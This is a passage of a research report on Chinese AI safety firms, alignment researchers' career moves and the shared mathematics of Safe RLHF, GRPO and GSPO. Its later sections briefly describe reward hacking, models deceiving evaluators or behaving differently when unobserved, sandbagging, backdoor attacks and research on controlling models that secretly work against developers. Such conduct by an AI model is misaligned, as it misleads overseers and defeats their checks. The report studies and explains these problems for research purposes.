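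RealAI's services include attacking customers' models to find weaknesses, testing how well they handle unusual inputs, filtering content and monitoring systems after release. It also researches interpretability (how models work internally), loss of control and AI's moral point of view, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI.

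This makes RealAI the clearest safety business among these companies, though ChinaTalk notes that it also has lines of business unrelated to AI safety. RealAI would not say how many customers it has. Without revenue figures, we cannot tell whether customers pay for its research on loss of control or whether RealAI funds that research from more ordinary work.

Shengshu's main business is capabilities work, since people use a video model to produce video. To sell the product, it also needs content safety, such as preventing sexual images of real people.

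The amounts Shengshu and RealAI have raised would be a poor measure of how much investors value safety. Shengshu could need much more money than RealAI even if investors were equally keen on both, because training a video model takes a great deal of computing power, whereas a security company can test models its customers have already trained. Start-ups also often announce funding rounds without giving the amount. Knowing how many graduates of Zhu's group joined each company, and what they work on there, would help more in comparing the companies' effects on the group.

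### The market for testing and compliance

Much of the demand for safety services in China comes from regulation. A company has to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it can offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 filings so far, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek.

A filing requires a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories. Companies also have to show that their models give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that this involves running 20,000 to 70,000 questions, partly to check that the model doesn't refuse ordinary requests.

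Small companies can pay for help with generative AI filings. A ChinaTalk writer contacted vendors on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a member of a Peking University student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One promised to prepare the documents in 15 working days, expected the regulator to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the filing failed. The vendor would write the documents but the customer would have to improve the model, so a start-up could pay for this service without making its model any safer.

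Companies may recover some of these costs. Many local governments require a successful filing for rewards, research subsidies or cheaper computing. Some advertise payments of hundreds of thousands of yuan or more, but often limit them to local companies or first-time applicants, or award them competitively.

Estimates of the whole market are much less reliable than these prices. BotSmart, a company that sells compliance services and tests of models' "ideological alignment", claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. The company puts annual growth at 22.3 percent, but its market figures imply about 28 percent. ChinaTalk also doubts the forecast, partly because it assumes that regulation will keep increasing.

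BotSmart's figure of 89 billion yuan for 2024 seems to cover far more than compliance paperwork. If help with each of the 6,000 filings had cost 80,000 yuan, the total would be 480 million yuan, or about half of one percent of that figure. This calculation leaves out what large companies spend on filtering and testing, but BotSmart's figure probably also includes a good deal of general cybersecurity. It is not a realistic estimate of what a university spin-off could earn from testing models.

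A spin-off would also face large competitors. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products. Although Zhipu came out of Tsinghua and bought Lingxin, it has said that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

Demand for frontier safety testing may stay limited for now. ChinaTalk observes that regulators have focused on political and social content and have reacted little when leading Chinese models do badly on tests of weapons misuse. Start-ups that build on an open-weight model also face less compliance work if its developer has already been through the review.

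AI agents could change this, because lists of banned words are of little use against a system that makes payments or operates other software. If regulators hold companies liable for what their agents do, companies will have more reason to pay for tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. Until then, content safety is probably a more reliable source of revenue for a professor who starts a safety company than research on deception or loss of control.

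### Does a company help or displace its founder's safety research?

A company can help an alignment group in ways a university can't easily match, by paying for staff and computing and giving researchers access to real customers. Lingxin could have shown Huang's group how people in distress behave outside a two-week trial. RealAI can test systems that developers would not give to a university, and it often publishes high-quality safety papers, according to ChinaTalk. If this research would not have happened otherwise, the company has increased the amount of safety work.

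Running a company takes time away from a professor's university work. Students may choose topics that suit the company's products, especially if they hope to work there, and customers may not want researchers to publish the faults they find. Even a safety company can draw people away from studying new risks if it has more need for them to fill in regulatory documents.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which effect is larger. RealAI's joint research with Zhu's group gives some support to the more favourable view. Lingxin and PsiBot are harder to judge because both grew out of subjects other than safety. Neither company necessarily took anyone away from safety research, and there is little sign that either paid for much of it.

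A few disclosures would help to separate the two effects:

- **Time:** the number of days a professor spends on each company, and whether the work is part-time or on leave. A large commitment followed by fewer safety projects would suggest displacement.
- **Students:** how many work on company projects, who chose the topics, and whether the company can stop publication. Students moving from safety projects to product development would be stronger evidence than a change in the professor's title.
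- **Money:** how much company funding goes to the university group, and for which projects. New doctoral places in safety research would support the case that the company helps.
- **Company work:** how many staff and how much revenue belong to frontier safety, content compliance and other products.

Universities collect some information about professors' work for companies. Tsinghua's form records the days they work and their pay, and Peking University requires approval before a professor uses students for an outside post. The 2015 law also requires public universities to report each year to their supervising authorities which results they have commercialised and how they divided the income.

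Little of what professors do in these companies has to be made public. Beijing requires its municipal universities to announce staff members' company roles internally, but Peking University and Tsinghua are not municipal universities, so the rules don't apply to them. A university could publish how many days staff spend on company projects, and how many students work on them, without publishing individual pay, which might raise privacy objections.

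## What do graduates of these groups work on after they move?

Graduates of the four alignment groups have gone to Qwen and DeepSeek to work on reasoning, to university posts in China, and to safety research in the United States. Public pages list career steps for 13 people, eight of whom went to companies, but give research topics for only six. None of the 13 is a clear case of redeployment, meaning a safety specialist's move to a job whose visible output is mainly capabilities work. A safety specialist here is someone whose first-author papers were mainly about safety. Chujie Zheng, who went from Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua to Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closest, but whether he counts depends on how broadly safety is defined.

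### How to classify a career

A simple method is to compare the papers a person wrote as first author before the move with their visible work in the two years after it. The later work includes papers, model reports that credit them, and the duties that they or their employer describe. Each item is marked "safety", "capabilities", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" is for work that has both aims, or where a reader could reasonably argue for either. The person gets the mark that more than half of the items share, or "mixed" if no mark has a majority.

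First-author papers are the best available guide to a researcher's expertise, because in machine learning the first author usually does most of the work. A middle author on a long list may have done a lot or very little.

A paper's first release date is the one that matters, because the conference version may appear after the researcher has moved. Zheng released a paper on faster alignment training in April 2024, six months before he joined Qwen, but it appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference. Going by the conference date would credit Qwen with work from his doctorate.

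A paper's title can also mislead readers about whether it is safety research. Jiaxin Wen, a master's student in Huang's group, wrote a paper with several colleagues, including the doctoral student Zhihong Shao. Shao's web page lists it as *Assisting Humans For Scalable Oversight*, followed by a long subtitle, while his CV lists it as *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. The first title suggests safety work, because scalable oversight means helping people supervise models on tasks they can't easily judge themselves, while the second suggests a programming aid. This report counts the paper as safety work because Wen presents it as research on supervising models.

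### Chujie Zheng

Zheng began his doctorate under Huang in 2020. He describes his earlier research as "LLMs for social good", mainly emotional support systems, a speciality of the group. In January 2024 he released a method for improving safety prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to avoid harmful answers. He joined Qwen as a researcher that October, while still a doctoral student, and helped build its QwQ reasoning models. He describes his work there as using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve how Qwen's models reason.

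His first-author papers since the move fit that description. ProcessBench tests whether models can find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a reinforcement learning algorithm, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) examines how to keep such training stable.

| Zheng's first-author paper | First release | Aim | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
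| AugESC | 2022 | Generate training conversations for emotional support | Capabilities |
| Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors | September 2023 | Correct a model's bias towards particular answer options | Mixed |
| On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding | January 2024 | Improve safety prompts | Safety |
| Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment | April 2024 | Make alignment training more efficient | Mixed |
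| *Joined Qwen* | *October 2024* | | |
| ProcessBench | December 2024 | Find errors in mathematical reasoning | Capabilities |
| Group Sequence Policy Optimization | July 2025 | Improve reinforcement learning | Capabilities |
| Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs | December 2025 | Keep reinforcement learning stable | Capabilities |

Only one of Zheng's four earlier papers in the table is clearly about safety, so his earlier work is mixed. His later work is on capabilities. The table leaves out his older papers on dialogue, some of which he may have led. Most of those are about making chatbots more knowledgeable or empathetic, so counting them probably wouldn't make most of his earlier work about safety.

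Under a broader definition of safety that included emotional support and the correction of answer bias, three of the four earlier papers would qualify and Zheng's move would be redeployment. The narrower definition seems better, because an emotional support system is a use for a model. It may need a lot of safety work, but its aim is to help the user. The bias in the multiple-choice paper is also unrelated to prejudice against groups of people.

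Zheng had safety experience that a company could use. The online bibliography *Chujie Zheng* lists him as a co-author of papers on detecting offensive language in Chinese, types of unsafe behaviour in chatbots, and defending models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). It lists at least 40 papers under his name, but some, such as those on podcast summaries and searching for people, don't fit his career and are probably by someone else with the same name.

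His move from safety prompts to capabilities work also began before he joined Qwen and worked on reasoning there. From July to October 2024 he interned at 01.AI, another Chinese model developer, where he worked on its Yi-Lightning model.

Some of Zheng's work at Qwen is closer to safety than the table suggests. In May 2025 he co-wrote BARREL, a paper on making reasoning models more factual and reliable. In 2026 he co-wrote a paper with Tao Gui of Fudan University and others on training reward models to judge the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. That paper appears in the publication list *Junyang Lin*. It has at least 12 authors, so it is weak evidence of how Zheng spent his time.

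He also still lists trustworthiness and alignment among his research interests, though the latest news on that version of his page is from March 2025. The description of his current work, which is about reasoning, is better evidence of what he does now, because people can list an interest for years without working on it.

### Zhihong Shao

Shao joined Huang's group in 2019, a year before Zheng. Before his first DeepSeek paper, he was first or joint first author of eight others. Seven of these were on capabilities (generating text, answering questions or reasoning), so he was not a safety specialist. In one of the seven, on "synthetic prompting", a model writes worked examples for itself. The other paper, AdvExpander, generates altered text that can fool language models. It counts as mixed because people can use such text both to expose models' weaknesses and to improve their performance.

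Shao doesn't give a starting date at DeepSeek. His earliest DeepSeek paper is from January 2024, when he was still a doctoral student. Counting from that paper, the two years after his move end around January 2026. He was first author of *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), which describes a model trained for mathematics. He was also joint first author of a paper on DeepSeek's second coding model and a co-author of the paper on DeepSeek-Prover, a model that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check.

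These papers follow directly from Shao's university research. ToRA, a project he led with Zhibin Gou before working at DeepSeek, taught models to use external tools for mathematics. Shao says one of its models was the first open-source model to solve more than half of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and that DeepSeekMath was the first to do so without tools. DeepSeek continued this work with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that checks its own proofs for mistakes and tries to fix them before answering.

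Tech Buzz China's *SHAO Zhihong* (2026) lists Shao as a research scientist at DeepSeek in June 2026 and credits him with contributions to the company's V3 and R1 models. All of his recorded work over the two years is on capabilities. His June 2024 paper with Wen on supervising models comes closest to an exception, but it was a project of Huang's group.

Even in Shao's case, first authorship may not show who contributed which idea. *DeepSeekMath* introduced DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which other researchers usually cite as "Shao et al.". But Palomar (2025), in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, credits Song, the paper's fifth author, with proposing GRPO. Palomar supervised Song's doctorate and was celebrating his success, so he isn't a neutral source. His account is still plausible, since someone can lead a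 paper without having had its most famous idea.

Zheng and Shao had the same supervisor and overlapped in the group for years, but they brought different skills to their employers. A count based on group names would overstate how often companies move alignment researchers to other work. It would record Shao as an alignment researcher whom DeepSeek moved to mathematics, although he was already working on mathematical reasoning before he joined the company.

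### Thirteen careers

Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua seems to be the only one of the four with a public list of graduates and their employers. The list, hosted by the university, has 41 names. Twenty-three were undergraduates, most of whom went on to study in the United States. Only one person on the list left after 2019. The list omits Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang, who both finished doctorates under Zhu in 2022, and some of the jobs it shows as current may be years out of date.

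The table below includes everyone on the list who left as a postgraduate or postdoctoral researcher in 2017 or later and whose next post is given. It also includes six people with personal pages or university profiles. CoAI is Huang's group and TSAIL is Zhu's. The years show when people left the group or, for Zheng and Shao, when they began working for the company.

| Person | Former group | Earlier topic | Employer or next post | Topic after the move |
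|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chujie Zheng (2024) | CoAI | Mixed: safety prompts, emotional support | Alibaba (Qwen) | Capabilities: reasoning |
| Zhihong Shao (2024) | CoAI | Capabilities: question answering, reasoning | DeepSeek | Capabilities: mathematics, code |
| Jiaxin Wen (2025) | CoAI | Mixed: dialogue, then toxicity and oversight | University of California, Berkeley | Safety: deception, control of AI |
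| Yinpeng Dong (2022) | TSAIL | Safety: attacks on models | Tsinghua University | Safety: large models |
| Tianyu Pang (2022) | TSAIL | Mixed: trustworthy machine learning, generative models | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Mixed: training methods, vision, hidden attacks |
| Rui Zheng (2024) | Fudan NLP | Mixed: RLHF, robustness | Unknown | Unknown |
| Armando Fortes (2024) | TSAIL | Unknown | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Unknown |
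| Chao Du (2019) | TSAIL | Unknown | Alibaba | Unknown |
| Jingwei Zhuo (2019) | TSAIL | Unknown | Alibaba | Unknown |
| Chang Liu (2019) | TSAIL | Unknown | Microsoft Research Asia | Unknown |
| Xingxing Wei (2019) | TSAIL | Unknown | Beihang University | Unknown |
| Zihao Xiao (2018) | TSAIL | Unknown | RealAI | Unknown |
| Bei Chen (2017) | TSAIL | Unknown | Microsoft Research Asia | Unknown |

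Of the eight people who went to companies, three joined Alibaba, two joined Microsoft Research Asia, and one each joined DeepSeek, RealAI and Sea AI Lab. Four went to universities, and Rui Zheng's next post is unknown. Nobody in the table went to ByteDance, Zhipu or a state laboratory, though the alumni list includes one older master's graduate at ByteDance. The table also includes nobody from Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, so it can't show whether his students go into alignment or robotics.

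Most of the graduates whose later work is unknown left by 2019, when large language models were a much smaller business. Even if their work were known, it would be a poor guide to what Qwen or DeepSeek gives graduates to work on in 2026.

Only five people in the table have known topics both before and after the move. Dong is the only one whose earlier work was mainly safety, and he stayed at Tsinghua. Because the table includes no confirmed safety specialist who joined a company, we can't use it to estimate how often companies reassign such people to other work, and the lack of confirmed cases is no reason to think that reassignment is rare.

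### Who kept working on safety?

The clearest examples are outside the large Chinese companies. Dong worked on efficient attacks on deep learning systems, which help researchers find weaknesses in those systems. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua from 2022 and has been an assistant professor in its College of AI since February 2025. Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG* lists the safety and alignment of large models among his fields. It also lists general machine learning and generative AI, so someone applying the method more strictly might mark his current work as mixed.

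Wen's path was less direct. He is first or joint first author of six papers on his page. Three are about dialogue or storytelling, and one is about models that rely on misleading shortcuts in their training data. The other two, on hidden toxicity and on supervising models, are safety work from 2023 and 2024. Counting all six equally classifies him as "mixed", although by 2024 he described his interests as AI safety and alignment. This method can therefore miss people who change direction during their degree.

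Wen interned on Zhipu's foundation model team in 2023 and on a reasoning team at Ant, the financial technology company, in 2024. He also says he co-led development of the code interpreter for ChatGLM3, a Zhipu model, and worked on its mathematical reasoning. This was capabilities work, though he had a strong interest in safety. His case shows that an internship can take a student away from safety for a few months without determining what they do next.

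In summer 2024 Wen joined MATS, a programme in Berkeley, California, that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He studied how RLHF can unintentionally teach models to deceive people, and how to limit the damage from a model that is secretly working against its developers. MATS's page *Jiaxin Wen* now lists him as a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. He had been looking for doctoral or research posts in "superalignment", meaning the alignment of systems more capable than people. His is the only move in the table to a foreign safety organisation.

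There is less evidence of people who kept doing safety work in companies. Pang went to Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean internet company. ML Anthology's *Pang, Tianyu*, a list of his papers, includes 2025 work on reinforcement learning, the mix of data for training language models, and recognising which way objects are facing. One of these papers is on backdoor attacks, in which someone hides a trigger in a model that later makes it misbehave. Pang is a co-author, not the first author, of these papers, but they suggest that some safety research continued alongside the other work.

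Xiao joined RealAI, the security company, so he is the person in the table most likely to have done safety work for a business. According to a Tsinghua University profile, Zhu co-founded RealAI and has been its chief scientist since 2018, the year Xiao graduated. Xiao therefore went directly from a professor's group to that professor's company. But RealAI also does work unrelated to safety, and Xiao's duties there are unknown.

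One of Rui Zheng's co-authors on RLHF research began an internship with ByteDance's Responsible AI team in August 2023. They worked on the problem of reward models giving unreliable scores, which affects both safety and capabilities. The table covers only first jobs, so it doesn't include this internship.

Rui Zheng shows how hard it is to classify RLHF researchers, since either a safety team or a reasoning team could have used his skills. His first-author papers cover how to stabilize RLHF training, how to help its effects generalize to new situations, and which training examples make a model robust. He described his recent work as both aligning models with human preferences and improving their reasoning. He was due to graduate in June 2024 and was looking for a postdoctoral position.

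Many people with a stronger safety record haven't reached the job market yet. Zhexin Zhang, a doctoral student under Huang, has published on safety tests, jailbreak defences and the theft of training data. The publication list *Zhexin Zhang* includes a 2026 paper on the safety of models that use tools. Huang and Zhu have other current students who describe safety as their main interest. These students' first jobs will be a much better test of redeployment than most of the careers in the table.

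### Who is missing from public pages?

Successful researchers are easier to trace. Shao was on MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35, and Zheng had many papers and popular software to publicize. Graduates who left research for ordinary engineering jobs or joined a company's compliance department have less reason to maintain a web page, though those in compliance may well use safety expertise every day.

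Company model reports are also weak evidence of what a researcher did, although they are good evidence that the researcher took part. Zheng lists the QwQ releases under the collective name "Qwen Team" and the Yi-Lightning report under "01.AI". The QwQ credit would be the same if he had spent a month testing the model for dangerous answers.

Safety work inside a company may never become public, because companies have more reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses than about faster training. University researchers publish their attacks and defences because papers help their careers. The method therefore probably makes people in companies look more focused on capabilities than they are, though the size of this bias is unknown.

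Zheng's case is less affected than most because he describes his own work in some detail. Shao's page covers his papers more than his duties, but he had a long record of research on reasoning before he moved. "Unknown" is the only fair label for anyone who has published nothing since moving, even if their employer is best known for capabilities work.

### Later moves

First jobs in this industry often don't last long, and Qwen lost several leaders in early 2026. Lin Junyang, its technical lead, submitted his resignation on 3 March, and Yu Bowen, head of post-training, left the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. Zhang (2026) counted Lin as the third senior figure to leave Qwen that year in *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*.

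Accounts of the other departures differ. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, which cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, and Li Kaixin, who worked on Qwen 3.5 and its vision models, left after Lin. But Geopolitechs reports that Hui had already joined Meta in January, and Caixin Global (2026) also dates his exit to that month, though in a timeline it labels as AI-generated. Several younger researchers reportedly left on the same day as Lin, and some could have come from alignment groups.

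None of the named leavers is known to have graduated from any of the four groups. Lin has a master's degree from Peking University, but that doesn't connect him to Yang's laboratory. The departures matter here mainly because Lin and Yu were Zheng's senior colleagues and co-wrote ProcessBench. A new manager can change what a researcher works on at the same company, and a public page may not show the change for a year or more.

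Lin's reasons for leaving are unclear. In January he told a forum in Beijing why Chinese companies would struggle to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic. He said Alibaba's researchers were short of computing power and that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Standard, *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*). The same shortage would presumably affect a Qwen researcher who wanted to run large safety experiments unrelated to the next release.

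Alibaba later appointed Liu Dayiheng, another co-author of ProcessBench, to lead the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Zhou Hao took over post-training. In November 2026, Qwen denied a rumour that Zhou had also left and said it would sue the online publisher responsible, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Moves reported in the press would need confirmation from the people involved or their new employers before being added to a database.

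People also leave to start companies or join competitors. A former Qwen engineer launched an AI start-up in Shanghai in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026). Zhou Chang, formerly technical head of Alibaba's large model team, joined ByteDance in 2024 to lead work on images and other media for its Doubao model. Alibaba began arbitration against him over a non-compete agreement, according to the same AI-generated material from Caixin. Guo Daya, who wrote three DeepSeek papers with Shao, reportedly moved from DeepSeek to ByteDance, but the move remains unconfirmed.

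One person in the table, Chao Du, may have moved between companies. The alumni list places him at Alibaba, but someone of the same name co-authored several of Pang's 2025 papers, which suggests a later move to Sea AI Lab. Nobody in the table appears to have returned from a company job to a university. Dong and Wei went straight from postdoctoral research to academic posts, and Wen had only been an intern. If returns are rare, universities lose potential teachers as well as graduates, because people who have tested and trained the largest models would be well placed to teach the next group of safety students.

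## Why can the same training serve safety work and capabilities work?

A researcher who has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests knows much of how to train one to solve mathematics problems. Both jobs can use reinforcement learning, which works the same way whether the score measures harm or correct answers. Other safety skills, such as deciding what counts as harm or testing whether a model deceives people, have fewer uses outside safety.

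### What an alignment student learns to do

A doctoral student who wants to train a chatbot with RLHF first needs people to compare its answers, which takes a lot of organisation. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, describes how the researchers started with about 200 candidate raters and kept 70, who had to match the researchers' own answers at least 90 percent of the time. They then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch.

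The student uses the comparisons to train a scoring model. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

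The student then trains the chatbot to raise its score, and has to catch it exploiting the scoring model's mistakes. Scoring models usually make many. The helpfulness models that Dai and colleagues trained disagreed with the raters on 22 to 24 percent of test pairs. If a scoring model slightly overrates long answers, the chatbot may learn to pad everything it writes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

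One sign of reward hacking is a score that keeps climbing while new human ratings stay flat. The student can respond by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and retraining the scoring model on them.

DeepSeek's researchers tried retraining the scoring model in a capabilities project. *DeepSeekMath* describes updating it with the latest answers plus 10 percent of older data, because an old scoring model may no longer be good enough to supervise a language model that has improved. Someone who had learned this method by working on harmful answers could also use it on mathematical ones.

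### Safe RLHF puts a limit on harm

A single preference score can hide a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed plan may be more helpful than a refusal, but it is also more harmful. A rater who has to pick the "better" answer must weigh help against harm, and raters will do this differently.

Dai and colleagues asked raters to mark whether each answer was safe, then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, which scores harm. C gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones.

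The training makes the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm cost within a limit, d. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later variant of the method, the aim is to:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

E means the average over the prompts and the chatbot's answers to them. A hard limit is awkward to train on directly, so the method builds it into the score with a multiplier, λ (lambda):

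maximise E[R − λ(C − d)]

The multiplier sets how much extra helpfulness it takes to make up for one extra point of harm. It changes during training according to this rule, in which α controls the size of each step:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − d)

λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, and a higher λ makes harm count for more relative to helpfulness. In the first round of training, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost two points over the limit would have raised λ to about 1.02. Each increase is small, but λ keeps rising for as long as the chatbot exceeds the limit.

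The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Under the limit of −3 used in their second and third rounds, a chatbot that gave 98 answers with a cost of −4 and two with a cost of +20 would average about −3.5 and pass.

Other researchers have since changed the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also handle images.

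The 2023 experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model. Raters found 53.08 percent of its answers to the researchers' test prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45 percent. The chatbot also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the two versions using Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a single number. Based on human judgments, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer its answers about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

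This is strong evidence that the method worked on the harms tested, in a model that is small by today's standards. The researchers tested only single exchanges, so a user who built up to a harmful request over several messages might have got different results. Many of the test prompts also covered the same categories of harm that the raters had used in training.

Dai and colleagues also tried the ordinary approach of collecting one overall preference per pair of answers. Raters agreed with each other 61.65 percent of the time, less often than when they judged helpfulness alone (69 percent) or safety alone (66.53 percent). Training on the single preference made the chatbot clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers then replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed weight for harm and tested seven values. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness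 or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF.

### GRPO and GSPO improve the optimiser

Safe RLHF used a standard algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to update the chatbot. PPO needs an extra model, often about as large as the chatbot, to predict the chatbot's score. Training then makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and answers that score below it less likely. Running the extra model takes a lot of memory.

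Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's training algorithm, does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments) and the group average serves as the estimate. If answer i has score r(i), its advantage is:

A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When each answer gets a single score at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set.

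Palomar credits the algorithm to his former student Junxiao Song, and Shao doesn't claim it as his own idea on his web page.

*DeepSeekMath* breaks training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. The algorithm uses each reward to make the model more or less likely to produce certain text. A safety group and a mathematics team can therefore use the same algorithm with different questions and rewards.

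*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), whose first author is Zheng, changes another part of the calculation. To save time, developers train on answers from a slightly older version of the model. They correct for this with a probability ratio, which compares how likely the new and old versions are to produce the same text. They also clip the ratio, meaning that they limit how far one update can push the model. GRPO calculates a ratio for each token, but GSPO calculates one for the whole answer, y, to a prompt, x:

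s = (P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^(1/length of y)

GSPO's ratio for a whole answer is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose that in an answer of 100 tokens, the new version of the model is twice as likely to produce one token and equally likely to produce the rest. GRPO gives that token a ratio of 2, while GSPO gives the whole answer a ratio of about 1.007, so a few odd tokens have much less influence on the update. Qwen says it developed GSPO because GRPO could become severely unstable in long training runs and cause the model to collapse irreversibly. *Workflow-R1* (2026) notes that both algorithms use the same advantage formula.

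GSPO may work more because of its clipping than because it uses the ratio as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares versions with and without this weighting, keeping the clipping in both, in one experiment with one Qwen model and one mathematics dataset. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. According to *HISPO* (2026), GSPO also has the drawback of not distinguishing between the steps in a long chain of reasoning.

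Even if both objections hold, GSPO can be used for tasks other than reasoning. The formulas for the ratio and the advantage are the same whether the score measures correct mathematics, polite conversation or harm. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, uses GSPO unchanged for every task and stage.

### An example with two scores

In this illustration, which is not any company's method, a model gives four answers to a question. The first two are correct and score 1, while the other two are wrong and score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

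Now suppose the first answer is also harmful, with a harm cost of 2, and the multiplier is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 2 reduces its score from 1 to 0. The new mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Answer | Correctness score | Advantage | Harm cost | Score after harm cost | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
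| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the first set of scores makes the harmful answer more likely, and training on the second makes it less likely. Both use the same optimiser, so an engineer who can run the first version can run the second, as long as someone supplies the harm scores.

The multiplier also reflects a judgement about how bad the harm is. At 0.5, the harmful answer scores no lower than an ordinary wrong one. At 1, the scores would be −1, 1, 0 and 0, with the harmful answer lowest.

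Someone who knew only the optimiser could still make a serious mistake. If all four answers had a harm cost of 2, the scores would be 0, 0, −1 and −1. The advantages would then be +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the harm cost, because subtracting the group mean removes any cost that all the answers share. Training would make the correct but harmful answers more likely. To avoid this, a developer could include some harmless answers, such as refusals, in the group or handle the harm cost separately. Safe RLHF keeps separate advantages for reward and cost, although it calculates them with PPO.

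### What is harder to reuse

The cost model requires a definition of harm, which a mathematics team has little use for. Dai and colleagues used 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violations, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Experience managing raters helps with almost any post-training project, but knowing how to tell whether an answer discusses self-harm or encourages it is mostly useful for safety.

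Safety definitions don't always apply to other safety work either. The 14 categories mainly cover content safety. They include weapons and terrorism, but not a model hiding its abilities from evaluators or acquiring permissions it shouldn't have. A cost model trained on these categories could assign a low harm cost to a language model's polite but false answer about what it has just done.

Tests for deception are even harder to turn into ordinary training. A scoring model is usually given only the answer, and a successful lie looks like a good answer, so researchers need other evidence to detect it. They might compare what the model being tested tells users with information they know it has, or check whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

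In capabilities work, a good test is often also a good source of reward. If a program can check a mathematical answer, developers can train on the result. Training on a deception test is risky because the model may just learn to pass the test instead of becoming more honest, and the test results can't easily show which happened. Researchers therefore need to keep some tests out of training, and someone has to be willing to act on the results.

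Safety research also examines how training fails. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, another paper from Yang's group, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. They argue that a model tends to keep the patterns it learned from its largest datasets. A model first learns to predict text from far more data than is used to align it, so later training disturbs the alignment much more than it disturbs that earlier learning. "Resist" in the title refers to this tendency and doesn't imply that the models had intentions.

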